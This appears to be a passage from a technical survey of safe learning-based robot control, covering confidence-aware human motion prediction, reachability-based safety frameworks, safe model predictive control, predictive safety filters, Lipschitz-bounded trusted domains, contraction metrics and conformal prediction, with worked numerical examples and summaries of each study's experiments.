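A robot can also measure how well a model is doing from the latest observations. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, did this for a small quadcopter sharing a room with a walking person. The model in question predicts the person's motion, not the robot's. It assumes that the person is heading for a known place, and gives each possible step u from position x a value Q(x, u), which is lower the further the person would have to walk in total after choosing that step. The probability of each step is

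P(u) ∝ exp(β Q(x, u))

If β is large, the person almost always takes the best step, and if β is zero, all steps are equally likely. Researchers traditionally call β the rationality coefficient. Fisac and colleagues instead treat it as confidence in the model, because the model can badly predict the steps of someone who is acting sensibly, such as a person walking around a coffee spill that the robot has not detected.

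The robot keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each candidate value of β, and updates it after every step by Bayes' rule:

new belief in β ∝ P(u | x, β) × old belief in β

Suppose the person can step towards the goal, with Q = 0, or off course, with Q = −2. The robot initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to each of two values of β, 0.2 and 2.

| | β = 0.2 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the step towards the goal | 60% | 98% |
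| Probability of the off-course step | 40% | 1.8% |
| Belief before any step | 50% | 50% |
| Belief after one off-course step | 96% | 4% |

After one off-course step, the predicted chance of another rises from 21% to 38%, so the planner has to leave more room. Confidence returns more slowly, since the person would have to take seven steps in a row towards the goal before β = 2 became the more likely value again. The actual system uses about ten values of β and lets the belief drift slowly back towards an even spread, which gives old observations less weight.

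### The quadcopter and its tracking bound

The planner rejects any point on a path where the predicted probability of a collision exceeds 1%. This deals with uncertainty about the person, but the quadcopter may also stray from its planned path. Fisac and colleagues handled this with FaSTrack, which assumes a limit on disturbances such as wind. It computes in advance the furthest a robot can stray from any plan and a controller that keeps it within that distance. This gives a box around each planned position. If the quadcopter must stay out of a 0.3 m square centred on the person and the box is 0.2 m wide, the planner adds up the probability that the person is anywhere in a 0.5 m square around the planned position.

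The system's total risk can be higher than 1%, because the planner takes the highest risk at any one moment as the risk of the whole path. The excess is smaller than it would be if the risks at different moments were independent, because people move continuously and the quadcopter constantly replans. But Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation tends to underestimate the risk. In the journal version, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) describe the paths as collision-free "to a good approximation" at the probability the user specifies.

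The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter, comparing the adaptive β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10:

- When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions performed similarly.
- When people walked around a spill that was missing from the robot's map, the adaptive version kept further away from them than either fixed version and reached its own goal sooner.
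- When people headed for a goal that was missing from the model, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive version was several seconds faster.

In these tests, measuring confidence improved safety or speed without reducing the other. The recorded people could not react to the quadcopter, which matches the method's assumption that people won't react to the robot. The researchers also demonstrated the method on a real quadcopter, a Crazyflie 2.0, flying around a person, but gave no comparative figures.

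*A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018) extended the method to several robots and people. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) write in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* that robots in the earlier demonstrations dealt with at most two people and had to move slowly because the predictions took so long to compute. Their own method simulates many possible futures for each person in parallel on a graphics processor. It produces 125 predictions a second, about 300 times faster than an equivalent method on an ordinary processor, and they used it to steer a real robot among several people.

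### From a person to the robot's own motion

The belief update would work for any model that assigns probabilities to outcomes, including a model of the robot's own dynamics. The formula for P(u) would not apply, because it describes someone choosing steps towards a goal. A robot could instead keep a belief about the size of its model error ε. Suppose ε is normally distributed with a standard deviation of either 1 cm or 5 cm, with equal belief in each. A single error of 3 cm would raise the belief in 5 cm from 50% to 94%.

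The quadcopter demonstration did not test this. FaSTrack fixed its bound on the robot's own motion before the flight, and the belief about β provided no check on that bound. If the wind had exceeded the assumed limit, the quadcopter could have left its box while its predictions of the person remained accurate.

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) had already built a check on the robot's own dynamics. Their framework treats model error as an unknown, state-dependent disturbance and fits a Gaussian process to it. At each state, the Gaussian process gives an interval that should contain the disturbance with 95% probability. A reachability analysis then finds the safe set, the states from which a backup controller can avoid the floor and ceiling for any disturbance within those intervals. A learning controller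 can take any action inside the safe set, and the backup controller takes over at the edge.

The reachability analysis takes seconds or longer, so between updates the robot uses new measurements to compute the probability that the disturbance is still within its old interval. If this probability falls below a chosen threshold, the backup controller takes over, even if the robot is in the middle of the safe set. For example, the interval at some state might be ±1 m/s², centred on an estimate of zero, with a 95% probability of containing the disturbance. If new measurements move the estimate to 0.8 m/s² without changing the standard deviation, that probability falls to 65%.

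In theory, the robot stays safe indefinitely if the intervals are correct at every state on some closed boundary that surrounds it and lies inside the safe set. Checking this requires a joint probability over many states, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 at a time. The experiments therefore checked only the robot's current state. This gives the much weaker guarantee that the backup controller has at least the computed probability of not making the robot less safe at that moment.

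The researchers tested the framework on real quadrotors learning to control their height:

- In the first test, the learning controller started with no skill at all and let the quadrotor fall. The backup controller stopped the fall with full thrust, and within a minute the quadrotor was roughly following its target heights. The safe set was fixed in advance and the online check was off.
- In the second, the quadrotor computed a new safe set from only ten seconds of data, and this set was too large. The online check detected measurements near the edge of their intervals and kept the quadrotor away from the floor until a better set was ready.
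- In the third, the researchers switched on a fan that the model did not include. Without the online check, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. With the check, it stayed out of the airflow near the floor.

The safety method slowed learning in the first test, because the backup controller intervened often and the data recorded during its interventions didn't show how the learning controller would have performed. In the third test, the method kept the quadrotor from following part of its target path for the rest of the flight. The analysis also covered only two state variables, height and vertical speed, and Fisac and colleagues note that reachability analysis scales poorly to more variables.

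### Shared errors and late warnings

The networks in Kahn's method can agree and still be wrong, because they all have the same structure and learn from resamples of the same data. If a thin cable does not show up in an image of 16 by 16 pixels, they may all predict a clear path, and the robot will fly at full speed. Increasing λ would make little difference, because s would be close to zero. Recalibration would help only if the calibration set contained enough such cables, and even then it would lower confidence for every image that looked like a clear path.

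Comparing predictions with measurements can expose an error that all the networks share, but only after the robot has recorded something surprising. That can still leave enough time to react. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies model confidence to a neural network that predicts the motion of other cars. In one case study, a robot car with the right of way approached a junction at 21 m/s when a human-driven car started to pull out. The network had predicted that this car would stay still, like the cars around it. The robot car detected a possible collision 47.8 m before the stop line when it used the confidence check, but only 5.83 m before the line without it, and in that case it crashed despite braking as hard as it could. Stopping at the line would require braking at 4.6 m/s² from 47.8 m away, but at 38 m/s², almost four times the acceleration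 of gravity, from 5.83 m.

The warning came in time because the other car's movement was visible before the two cars met. A robot often has no such early evidence about its own dynamics and, like the cart in the earlier example, may learn nothing about its brakes until it uses them.

The fan test also suited the framework because the airflow grew stronger towards the floor, which let the quadrotor measure a small discrepancy before it reached a dangerous one. The framework's theory assumes that the disturbance changes gradually from one state to the next, but at the edge of a wet patch, friction can drop within a single step, and the robot may already be sliding when it first measures a discrepancy.

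A late warning helps only if the robot still has a safe action available. The general safety framework provides one by keeping the robot within its safe set, but only if the intervals used to compute that set were correct. Kahn's planner has no backup controller, so if a warning comes late, the only protection is that the robot may already have slowed down.

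## Trusted regions and backup plans, 2018 onward

A robot's momentum can leave it with no safe action before anything has visibly gone wrong. Suppose a cart that can brake at 4 m/s² is driving at 5 m/s towards a wall 2 m away. It needs 3.1 m to stop, so it will crash even if its model is perfect. A check that looks one step of 0.1 s ahead misses this, because the cart covers only about half a metre per step. If the cart brakes as hard as it can, the check passes four times before the cart hits the wall at 3 m/s.

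A safe controller has to ensure that a safe action will be available at every later step, not just the next one. Fisac and colleagues did this by computing the full set of safe states, but only for two state variables. From 2018 onward, several groups used less computation by ensuring that the robot always had one way back to safety from its current state, instead of computing the full set.

### Plans that end in a safe region

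*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) starts from a small safe region and a backup controller that keeps the robot inside it indefinitely. The paper's example is a car driving slowly near the centre of its lane, with a simple controller that holds it there. The robot may leave the region only while it has a plan for returning.

The plan has to work for every version of the dynamics that the Gaussian-process bound allows. The planner therefore predicts a region for each future step, in the shape of an ellipsoid, and the sequence of ellipsoids forms a reachable tube. It builds the tube as follows:

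1. Start from the measured state, which is a single point.
2. Pass the present ellipsoid through a linear approximation of the physics model, which turns one ellipsoid into another.
3. Add the Gaussian-process error bound βσ at the centre of the ellipsoid, plus allowances for how much the unknown part of the dynamics can vary across the ellipsoid and for the curvature that the linear approximation leaves out.
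4. Enclose the result in a new ellipsoid and repeat for the next action.

Suppose that, in one dimension, the physics model is "next position = position + action", the error bound βσ is always 5 cm, and the unknown part of the dynamics changes by at most 0.1 cm for each centimetre of difference in position or action. If the position is known to within r, the next position is known to within 1.1r + 5 cm. The tube grows much more slowly if each planned action includes feedback, which corrects for any deviation from the centre of the tube. If the feedback removes 40% of a deviation at each step, the next position is known to within about 0.71r + 5 cm.

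| Steps ahead | Half-width with fixed actions | Half-width with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cm | 5 cm |
| 3 | 17 cm | 11 cm |
| 5 | 31 cm | 14 cm |
| 20 | 286 cm | 17 cm |

The tube contains the robot even if the model makes the same error in the same direction at every step, because this calculation, unlike the approximations of Hewing and colleagues, does not treat the errors at different steps as independent.

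The planner accepts a sequence of actions only if every ellipsoid satisfies the constraints and the last one lies entirely inside the safe region. At each step it tries to find a new plan, and if it finds one, the robot executes that plan's first action. Otherwise, the robot executes the next action of the old plan, switching to the backup controller once the old plan runs out.

### Why safety persists

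Koller and colleagues cannot show that a new plan will exist at every step, so the robot keeps its old plan to fall back on. Suppose it has a four-step plan that ends in the safe region. After the first action, its true state lies somewhere in the first ellipsoid, and the planner has already checked that the other three actions lead back to the safe region from anywhere in that ellipsoid. The robot therefore has a valid plan even if the planner doesn't find a better one. The same argument applies after each later action, provided the robot starts inside the safe region, where the backup controller is itself a valid plan.

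The total risk stays at most δ no matter how many times the robot replans, because the Gaussian-process bound holds for all states and actions at once.

However, the robot can only visit states from which it can provably return within the planning horizon. Koller and colleagues measured the effect of this restriction on a simulated inverted pendulum, which had to collect informative measurements without falling. The pendulum started with 25 measurements and an inaccurate physics model. With a horizon of one step, it could only go one step outside the safe region, and it soon stopped learning much. A horizon of four steps worked best. With five steps, the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit inside the safe region, so the pendulum explored less.

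The researchers recovered some of the lost progress by planning a second path alongside the certified return path. The second path extends further ahead, uses an approximate prediction of the uncertainty and is planned to advance the task. Both paths must begin with the same action, so the robot works towards its task but can always switch to the return path. Over 200 steps of continuous operation, this version gathered more information at every horizon except the one-step horizon.

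The experiment did not meet the theorem's conditions. Koller and colleagues fixed β at 2 instead of its theoretical value, as Berkenkamp and colleagues had done in earlier work. The safe region was a conservative part of the backup controller's true region of attraction, which nobody would know for a robot with unknown dynamics. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable region and controller are difficult to find in general.

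### A filter for any controller

In Koller's method, the same planner keeps the robot safe and determines how it does its task. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) separates these two functions. Its predictive safety filter takes an action proposed by any learning algorithm, or by a human driver, and searches for a plan that starts as close as possible to that action and ends in a safe region. If such a plan can start with the proposed action, the filter leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise, the robot executes the nearest action that can start such a plan.

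The filter also limits planning to states and actions where the model is trusted. For each planned step, it checks that the model's error region, at the chosen confidence level, is smaller than a fixed limit. It doesn't need an explicit map of the trusted states, so the set of them can grow automatically as new data improve the model.

To allow for the remaining error, the filter uses constraint tightening. The margin for a state i steps ahead is a fraction of the original limit:

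margin = ε₀ (1 − ρ^(i/2)) / (1 − ρ^(1/2))

Here ε₀ is the margin one step ahead, and ρ describes how quickly feedback can correct a deviation from the plan, with lower values meaning faster correction. Wabersich and Zeilinger used ε₀ = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99 in their experiment, which gives margins of 2% one step ahead, 20% ten steps ahead and 38% at the end of a 20-step plan. A feedback controller with this ρ must exist, but nobody has to construct it, because the robot corrects deviations by replanning.

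If the filter can't find a 20-step plan, it looks for a 19-step plan from the newly measured state, then an 18-step plan, and so on until the robot reaches the safe region. The margins ensure that a shorter plan exists if the model error stays within its limit, so the safety argument is similar to Koller's.

The main theorem guarantees that, for any chosen margin, some error limit is small enough to keep the robot safe with the desired probability, but it does not give that limit. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest lowering the limit until the robot satisfies its constraints in all of a large number of simulations, each using dynamics drawn from the model's distribution. If the true dynamics lie outside that distribution, the simulations won't reveal this.

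The filter was tested on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging straight down to upright, an angle of 180°, without going past 185°. The safe region was slow movement within 30° of hanging down, where the backup controller switches the motor off. After eight attempts, or about 30 seconds of motion, the learning algorithm had swung the pendulum up without breaking a limit. Without the filter, the same algorithm broke the limits. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

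### Turning the constraint into a cost

Searching for a whole sequence of actions at every step takes a lot of computation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022) do most of the computation before the robot acts, by expressing safety as an objective that ordinary reinforcement learning can minimise.

In the simplest version, every step in an unsafe state carries a penalty of 1, and every other step carries none. The value of a state is the expected sum of all future penalties, with each step counting 1% less than the one before. A state with a value below 1 must be safe, since an unsafe state would immediately add 1. But a low value doesn't guarantee safety in the distant future, because an unsafe step 500 steps ahead adds less than 0.01. The safety proof therefore also requires the expected value to fall at the next step from every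 safe state, which is similar to the Lyapunov condition of Berkenkamp and colleagues.

The true dynamics are unknown, so Curi and colleagues compute the worst value over all the dynamics within the model's error bound. They introduce an imaginary opponent that picks the next state from within the bound:

next state = μ + βση, with each component of η between −1 and 1

The opponent chooses η to maximize the cost, while a backup policy learns to keep it low. This training happens entirely inside the learned model. When the robot runs, the filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that keeps the next state's worst-case expected value below a threshold, assuming the backup policy takes over afterwards. The filter needs to plan only one step because the value already accounts for later steps. If the current state's value is above the threshold, the robot follows the backup policy until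 the value drops back below it.

Suppose the threshold is 0.3, and a proposed acceleration gives a value of 0.2 under the average model but 0.5 in the worst case. The filter rejects it and picks the nearest acceleration whose worst-case value is at most 0.3. A lower threshold makes the robot safer but more restricted.

Curi and colleagues tested the filter on two simulated tasks, each with 100 runs of 1,000 steps. In the first, an aircraft had to raise its nose from −0.2 radians without going above zero. Only the filter avoided all violations, and it earned about as much reward as the three other algorithms. In the second, the running robot HalfCheetah had to keep its average speed below 2. The filter and one other algorithm, Safe-CEM, always stayed within the limit. The filter earned more reward than Safe-CEM but slightly less than the two algorithms that broke the limit. The learned backup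 policy was essential in the first task because doing nothing doesn't keep the aircraft safe, whereas it does slow HalfCheetah down.

The guarantee covers a fixed number of steps, since unbounded noise will eventually push any system out of a bounded safe region. It also assumes that the model's error bound holds simultaneously for all states and actions, and that training finds the best backup policy against the worst opponent. The experiments used an ensemble of five neural networks as the model, and training a network does not guarantee that it reaches the optimum. These are weaknesses, but they replace the often harder requirement that an engineer supply a backup controller in advance.

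### Extending known errors to nearby states

Koller's tube requires a Gaussian process, whose computation becomes slow with large data sets. Neural networks can learn from millions of measurements but do not come with an error bound. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, supply one using a Lipschitz constant, L, which limits how fast the model error ε can change from one state and action to another. If z is a new state and action and zᵢ is one from the training data, then

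|ε(z)| ≤ |ε(zᵢ)| + L × (distance from z to zᵢ)

The robot knows its error at zᵢ because it has tried that action there. The trusted domain consists of every state and action within a radius r of a training point, and one bound E covers all of it:

E = L × (greatest distance to a training point) + (largest training error)

In the paper's one-dimensional illustration, L is 0.192, no point in the domain is more than 0.363 from the training data, and the largest training error is 0.116. The bound E is then 0.192 × 0.363 + 0.116 = 0.186. A planner that used the largest training error as its bound would have a 38% smaller margin.

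The robot has to stay inside the trusted domain even when its model is wrong by the full amount E. The planner can ensure this by keeping every planned state and action within r − E of a training point. For example, let the largest training error be 0.1 and r be 0.3. If L is 0.2, E is at most 0.16, and the plan can go up to 0.14 from the data. If L is 0.8, the bound rises to 0.34, which is larger than r, so the planner cannot certify any plan. A larger radius would help, but if L is 1 or more, no radius works, because the bound grows at least as fast as r.

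Small errors could still add up over a long plan. Knuth and colleagues prevent this with a feedback rule. At each step, the rule uses the learned model to find the action that should bring the robot exactly to its next planned state. The true dynamics differ from the model by at most E, so the robot ends each step within E of the plan. The rule requires at least as many independent controls as state variables, so it works for a robot arm that accepts a speed command for each joint but not for a car.

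L is unknown, so the researchers estimate it from measurements. They draw random pairs of state-action points, compute how fast the error changes between the two points in each pair, and record the largest value in each batch. They then fit the distribution that extreme-value theory predicts for the maxima of large batches. Their estimate is the upper limit of this distribution plus a margin, chosen so that the estimate should exceed the true L with a given probability. They use 97.5% for each of the three constants the method needs, so the overall guarantee holds with a probability of about 93%.

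This probability is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches. The researchers check the fit with a statistical test, but passing it only means that they found no evidence against the assumed distribution. The estimate could miss a narrow spike in the error between sampled points, as could an attempt to estimate a Gaussian process's norm bound from data. Knuth and colleagues also assume deterministic dynamics, because with random motion the same action from the same state could lead to two different outcomes, which would make the computed rate of change infinite.

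In their simulations, the robots stayed within the bound in every reported trial:

| Simulated robot | Training points | Bound E | Largest deviation from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test system, 70 trials | 9,000 | 0.215 | 0.199 |
| Simplified quadrotor, 100 trials | 9 million | 0.134 | about 0.01 |
| Robot arm, 25 trials | 2,475 | 0.111 | 0.038 |
| Robot arm with obstacles, 20 trials | 15,266 | 0.111 | 0.107 |

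The bound was more than ten times the quadrotor's largest deviation, so the planner avoided obstacles by far more than necessary. The arm near obstacles used 96% of its margin, so a slightly smaller bound would have failed. A planner that used a learned model but ignored the trusted domain did much worse. Its quadrotor strayed from its plans by 10.6 on average, although the training data covered positions only between −1 and 1. Restricting the planner to the trusted domain cut the average time to find a quadrotor plan from 15 minutes to 100 seconds, but increased the arm's planning time from 0.2 to 1.6 seconds.

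### Tracking a plan with fewer controls

*Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021) removes the requirement for as many controls as state variables. A car, for example, can't move sideways back onto its path within one step, but it can steer back gradually. Contraction theory studies whether the paths of a system converge over time. If a controller is contracting at rate λ and the model is exact, the distance between the robot and its plan shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt), apart from a constant factor.

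Model error pushes the robot away from the plan, and the further it strays, the larger the error can become. In simplified form,

rate of change of deviation ≤ −λ × deviation + (e + L × deviation)

where e is the bound on the model error along the plan itself. The net rate of convergence is therefore λ − L, and the deviation bound levels off at e/(λ − L). If λ is 0.5 per second and e is 0.02:

| L | Net rate of convergence | Deviation bound levels off at |
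|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | never, it keeps growing |

The full formula multiplies L by two factors. One arises because the method measures deviation with a learned metric, which weights some directions more heavily than others. The other accounts for the corrective commands, which can take the robot away from the actions in its training data. For the quadrotor in the paper, λ is 0.09 and L is 0.007, but the two factors are about 7.3 and 3.0. The net rate is 0.09 − 0.15 = −0.06, so the guaranteed bound keeps growing along the plan. The bound is still valid, but it can certify only plans that end before the tube outgrows the trusted domain.

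The planner builds a tree of short movements by trying random commands from states it has already reached. It computes the tube around each new movement and rejects the movement if the tube touches an obstacle or leaves the trusted domain. Because tubes grow faster where the model is poor, the remaining paths tend to run through well-measured regions.

Chou and colleagues compared their planner with four alternatives on three simulated systems. Two replaced the local error bound with a single number for the whole trusted domain, one kept the local bound but ignored the edge of the domain, and one used neither the local bound nor the edge of the domain. The table shows the number of trials in which the robot left its computed tube.

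| Error bound used | Plan kept in trusted domain | Car, 50 trials | Quadrotor, 65 trials | Rope, 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz bound | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average training error | Yes | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Largest training error | Yes | 0, but no plan in 19 | No plan in any trial | 6 |
| Largest training error | No | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Local Lipschitz bound | No | 43 | 65 | 9 |

The comparison separates the effects of the bound and the domain. Using the largest training error as the bound was too cautious for the quadrotor, which never got a plan, and not cautious enough for the rope, which left its tube in six of ten trials. The Lipschitz bound was just as unreliable outside the trusted domain, because the researchers had estimated L only inside it.

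The most impressive case is the rope, a simulated chain of ten links with 22 state variables and only two controls. But even if its ten successful trials were independent, they would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26% at the 95% confidence level. The method also estimates more constants than that of Knuth and colleagues. If it needs five, each correct with a probability of 97.5%, the combined guarantee holds with a probability of about 88%.

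### Exploring until the task is safe

All these methods can rule out a task because the robot's model of its dynamics is too uncertain. Suppose a robot 50 cm wide must pass through an 80 cm doorway. It can stray by at most 15 cm to either side, so if its tube has a half-width of 30 cm at the door, no safe plan exists. The robot may still be able to practise safely in the open room until the tube is narrow enough.

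*Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (Lew, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) makes this a two-stage procedure. The robot first looks for a plan that completes the task safely for every version of the dynamics still consistent with its data. If there is none, it makes a safe exploratory movement chosen to reduce its uncertainty, then tries again. To learn from few measurements, it uses a neural network trained beforehand on related systems and adapts only the last layer during operation. Under the paper's assumptions, the robot satisfies all its constraints with high probability over the whole task, including the exploration. One assumption is that the network can represent the new dynamics by changing its last layer alone. If a wet floor produces an effect that the earlier layers never learned, more data may not correct the model.

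With this procedure alone, a robot might stay safe forever but learn nothing useful about the doorway. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) addresses this problem for Gaussian-process models. The robot plans optimistically towards informative states, assuming the most favourable dynamics, but follows a plan only as far as the pessimistic bound allows. The paper proves that the robot learns the dynamics to within a chosen tolerance in finite time, as far as noise permits, and stays safe throughout with high probability. The robot does not need to be reset to a starting position between attempts. A second version of the method explores only as much as the task requires and comes close to the best performance possible under the safety constraints.

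In theory, this answers the concern that caution can perpetuate itself. But the proof still assumes the norm bound B, and "finite time" can be long. A robot could meet the theorem's conditions and still be of little use because it needs thousands of measurements before it enters the doorway.

### Backup controllers and dense data

One objection to these methods is that they assume the safety they are meant to provide. A backup controller must already be safe under dynamics that are not yet known, and a trusted domain requires data from the places where the robot must operate safely.

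The first problem is more serious for some robots than for others. A wheeled robot on level ground can stop, and a pendulum can hang with its motor off. A drone has to hover or land, and both depend on the aerodynamic effects it is trying to learn. Even stopping isn't always safe, since a robot parked on an icy slope may slide. However, the safe region can be small. In the methods of Koller and of Wabersich and Zeilinger, an engineer has to verify the backup controller only inside this region, which is much easier than verifying a controller for the whole task. The methods use the learned model to certify trajectories outside the region.

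The methods of Knuth et al. and Chou et al. don't need an existing controller, but they need more data. Consider a box with sides of length 1 in which every point must be within 0.1 of a measurement. A regular grid needs about 3 million measurements if states and actions together have six dimensions, as for the car, and about 700 trillion if they have 12, as for the simplified quadrotor.

The data do not have to be that dense everywhere. When L is small, a distant measurement is still informative, so a good physics model can replace a lot of data if it leaves only a smooth error to learn. The robot also needs data only along the routes it will take. Chou and colleagues trained the rope model on 41,000 points from three demonstrations and small variations around them. As a result, the rope could only be moved in similar ways. Methods from 2023 onward are designed to relax this limit.

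Collecting the data is also risky. Estimating L requires independent random samples of states and actions from the whole trusted domain. In a simulator, researchers can start a quadrotor in any position, at any speed, and try any command. On a physical robot, some of those samples would require fast movements near the limits of control, and neither guarantee covers the robot while it collects them. Koller and colleagues avoid this problem because their robot takes its first measurements under the backup controller, inside the safe region.

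## Calibrating a model's errors with conformal prediction, 2023 onward

Conformal prediction assumes that a learned model's next error is exchangeable with its recorded errors, meaning that every order in which they might have occurred is equally likely. It works with any model, however inaccurate, needs no norm bound or Lipschitz constant, and assumes nothing about the form of the dynamics. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer described the method in a 2005 book, and since 2023 several groups have used it to plan with imperfect models of a robot's own motion.

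### Ranking past errors

Roboticists mostly use split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration data separate from the training data. The separation matters because a model's errors on its own training data are usually smaller than its errors on new data. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the model and stop changing it.
2. Record n further moves and give each a score for how wrong the prediction was, such as the distance between the predicted and true next positions.
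3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose an acceptable failure rate α and take the k-th smallest score as the bound, q̂, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.

The prediction region for a new move contains every next state that would score at most q̂. If the score is a distance in the plane, the region is a circle of radius q̂ around the predicted position.

With 19 recorded errors and α = 0.1, k is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the bound is the second-largest error. This works because the errors are exchangeable, so when the new error is sorted with the other 19, it is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places. It is within the bound if it lands in one of the first 18, which happens with probability 18/20, or 90%. The same argument gives a probability of k/(n + 1) for any n, and rounding k up ensures that this is at least 1 − α. Tied errors can only raise the probability.

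Using n + 1 instead of n corrects a small bias. The ordinary 90th percentile of 20 errors is the 18th smallest, but a new error falls at or below it only 86% of the time (18/21). The conformal rule takes the 19th smallest, which gives 90.5% (19/21).

The bound is finite only if k is no larger than n. Rearranging (1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n gives

n ≥ 1/α − 1

A 90% prediction region needs at least 9 calibration scores, a 99% region needs 99, and a 99.9% region needs 999. With fewer scores, even the largest recorded error is too low a bound, so the only valid region is the entire state space.

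The guaranteed probability is an average over calibration sets as well as over new moves, but an engineer may calibrate a robot only once. If the 19 scores are independent, the resulting regions have an 8% chance of covering less than 80% of new moves. With 999 scores, the true coverage of a 90% region will almost always be between 88% and 92%.

*Conformal prediction* (2024) warns that the basic method does not work for time series without modification. If a robot drives from carpet onto ice, or its tyres wear down, its latest error is more likely than earlier ones to be the largest, so the ranking argument fails. Moves sampled at random from the conditions in which the robot will be used come closer to being exchangeable. Weighted and adaptive versions relax the exchangeability requirement in different ways.

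### Average, local and conditional coverage

Split conformal prediction guarantees only average, or marginal, coverage. Suppose a robot makes 90% of its moves on dry floor, where its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and 10% on wet floor, where the standard deviation is 5 cm. With plenty of data, a single 90% error bound for both floors is 2.1 cm.

| | Single bound | Coverage | Separate bounds | Coverage |
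|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 2.1 cm | 96% | 1.6 cm | 90% |
| Wet floor | 2.1 cm | 33% | 8.2 cm | 90% |

Ideally, the region would have 90% coverage at every individual state and action, which is called conditional coverage. Marques and Berenson cite a proof that no method can guarantee this from finite data, except by giving a useless region that contains everything. This is because the error could have a narrow spike at any state the robot has not visited, and conformal prediction makes no assumption that rules this out. A norm bound is impossible to verify from data for the same reason.

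Local coverage is a workable compromise. The engineer divides the states and actions into a finite number of groups and ranks the errors separately in each, as in the right-hand half of the table. The guarantee then holds on average within each group. However, each group needs its own calibration data, which are scarcest for rare conditions. If 1% of a robot's moves are on ice, it needs about 900 moves to collect the nine icy ones that a 90% bound requires.

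### One step or a whole trajectory

When each step of a plan has a 90% region, the chance of staying inside all the regions can be below 90%. One way to combine the steps is the union bound, under which the probability of at least one failure is no higher than the sum of the individual failure probabilities. With ten steps and a failure rate of 10% each, the sum is 100%, so the bound gives no guarantee. For 90% coverage over all ten steps, each step can have a failure rate of only 1%, which takes at least 99 calibration scores. For 400 steps, the limit per step falls to 0.025%, and the minimum rises to 3,999 scores.

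The union bound does not require the failures to be independent, but it can be conservative. If the same 1% of runs fail at all ten steps, the robot stays inside its regions in 99% of runs, while the union bound guarantees only 90%.

The alternative is to give each trajectory one score, such as its largest error at any step, and rank the trajectories by score. The errors within a trajectory can then depend on each other in any way, as long as the trajectories are exchangeable. The drawback is that a recording of 400 steps provides one score instead of 400.

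*Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty-Aware Planning with Diffusion Dynamics Model* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents PlanCP, a method that ranks whole trajectories. It uses a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it in stages until a complete trajectory remains. During training, PlanCP measures the squared distance between each generated trajectory and an expert's, takes a high quantile of these distances, and adds it to the training loss. This encourages the model to improve on the trajectories it reproduces worst. This training step does not provide a guarantee for new trajectories, because the model is scored on the same trajectories it was fitted to.

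After training, PlanCP calibrates on fresh trajectories, using total reward as the score. The resulting interval predicts a plan's reward, not the robot's position or whether it will hit something. In three simulated mazes, the average reward rose from 119.5 with the original diffusion planner to 125.3 with PlanCP. The calibrated interval was narrower in one maze, slightly wider in another and almost the same in the third. With α = 0.1, the published formula leaves out a tenth of the ranks at each end, so the interval should contain about 80% of rewards.

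In two of the mazes, PlanCP's average reward was below its interval. A few very bad runs can cause this, and those runs matter most for safety. An interval for position would need a different score, such as the greatest distance between the planned and actual paths. Sun and colleagues did not test PlanCP on a physical robot.

### Correcting a model region by region

Marques and Berenson's method, Local Uncertainty Conformal Calibration (LUCCa), calibrates single steps and gives different parts of the state-action space different bounds. It starts with a model that predicts a normal distribution for the next state, with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ that describes the spread in each direction. If y is the true next state, the score is the Mahalanobis distance:

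R = √((y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ))

In one dimension, the score is the error divided by the predicted standard deviation. An error of 3 cm scores 3 if the predicted standard deviation is 1 cm, but 1 if it is 3 cm. In several dimensions, the prediction region is an ellipsoid that is longer in the directions where the model is less certain, so the robot does not have to keep the same distance from obstacles on all sides.

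If the model's distribution were correct, R² would follow a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are state variables. For a robot with four state variables, R² would be at most 7.78 in 90% of cases. LUCCa compares this value, written χ², with the one found by calibration, and multiplies the model's covariance by the ratio:

ξ = q̂² / χ²

If q̂ is 5, for example, ξ is 25/7.78 = 3.2, and the region becomes √3.2 = 1.8 times as long in every direction. A ξ of 1 means the model's original region was the right size, and a ξ below 1 means it was too large.

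LUCCa uses a decision tree to make ξ depend on the state and action. The tree sorts moves into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot is more than 2 m from the left wall. The method fits the tree to one part of the calibration data, choosing questions that group moves with similar scores. It then uses the rest of the data to compute a separate q̂ and ξ for each group. It splits the data because scores used to choose the groups would no longer be exchangeable with the score of a new move.

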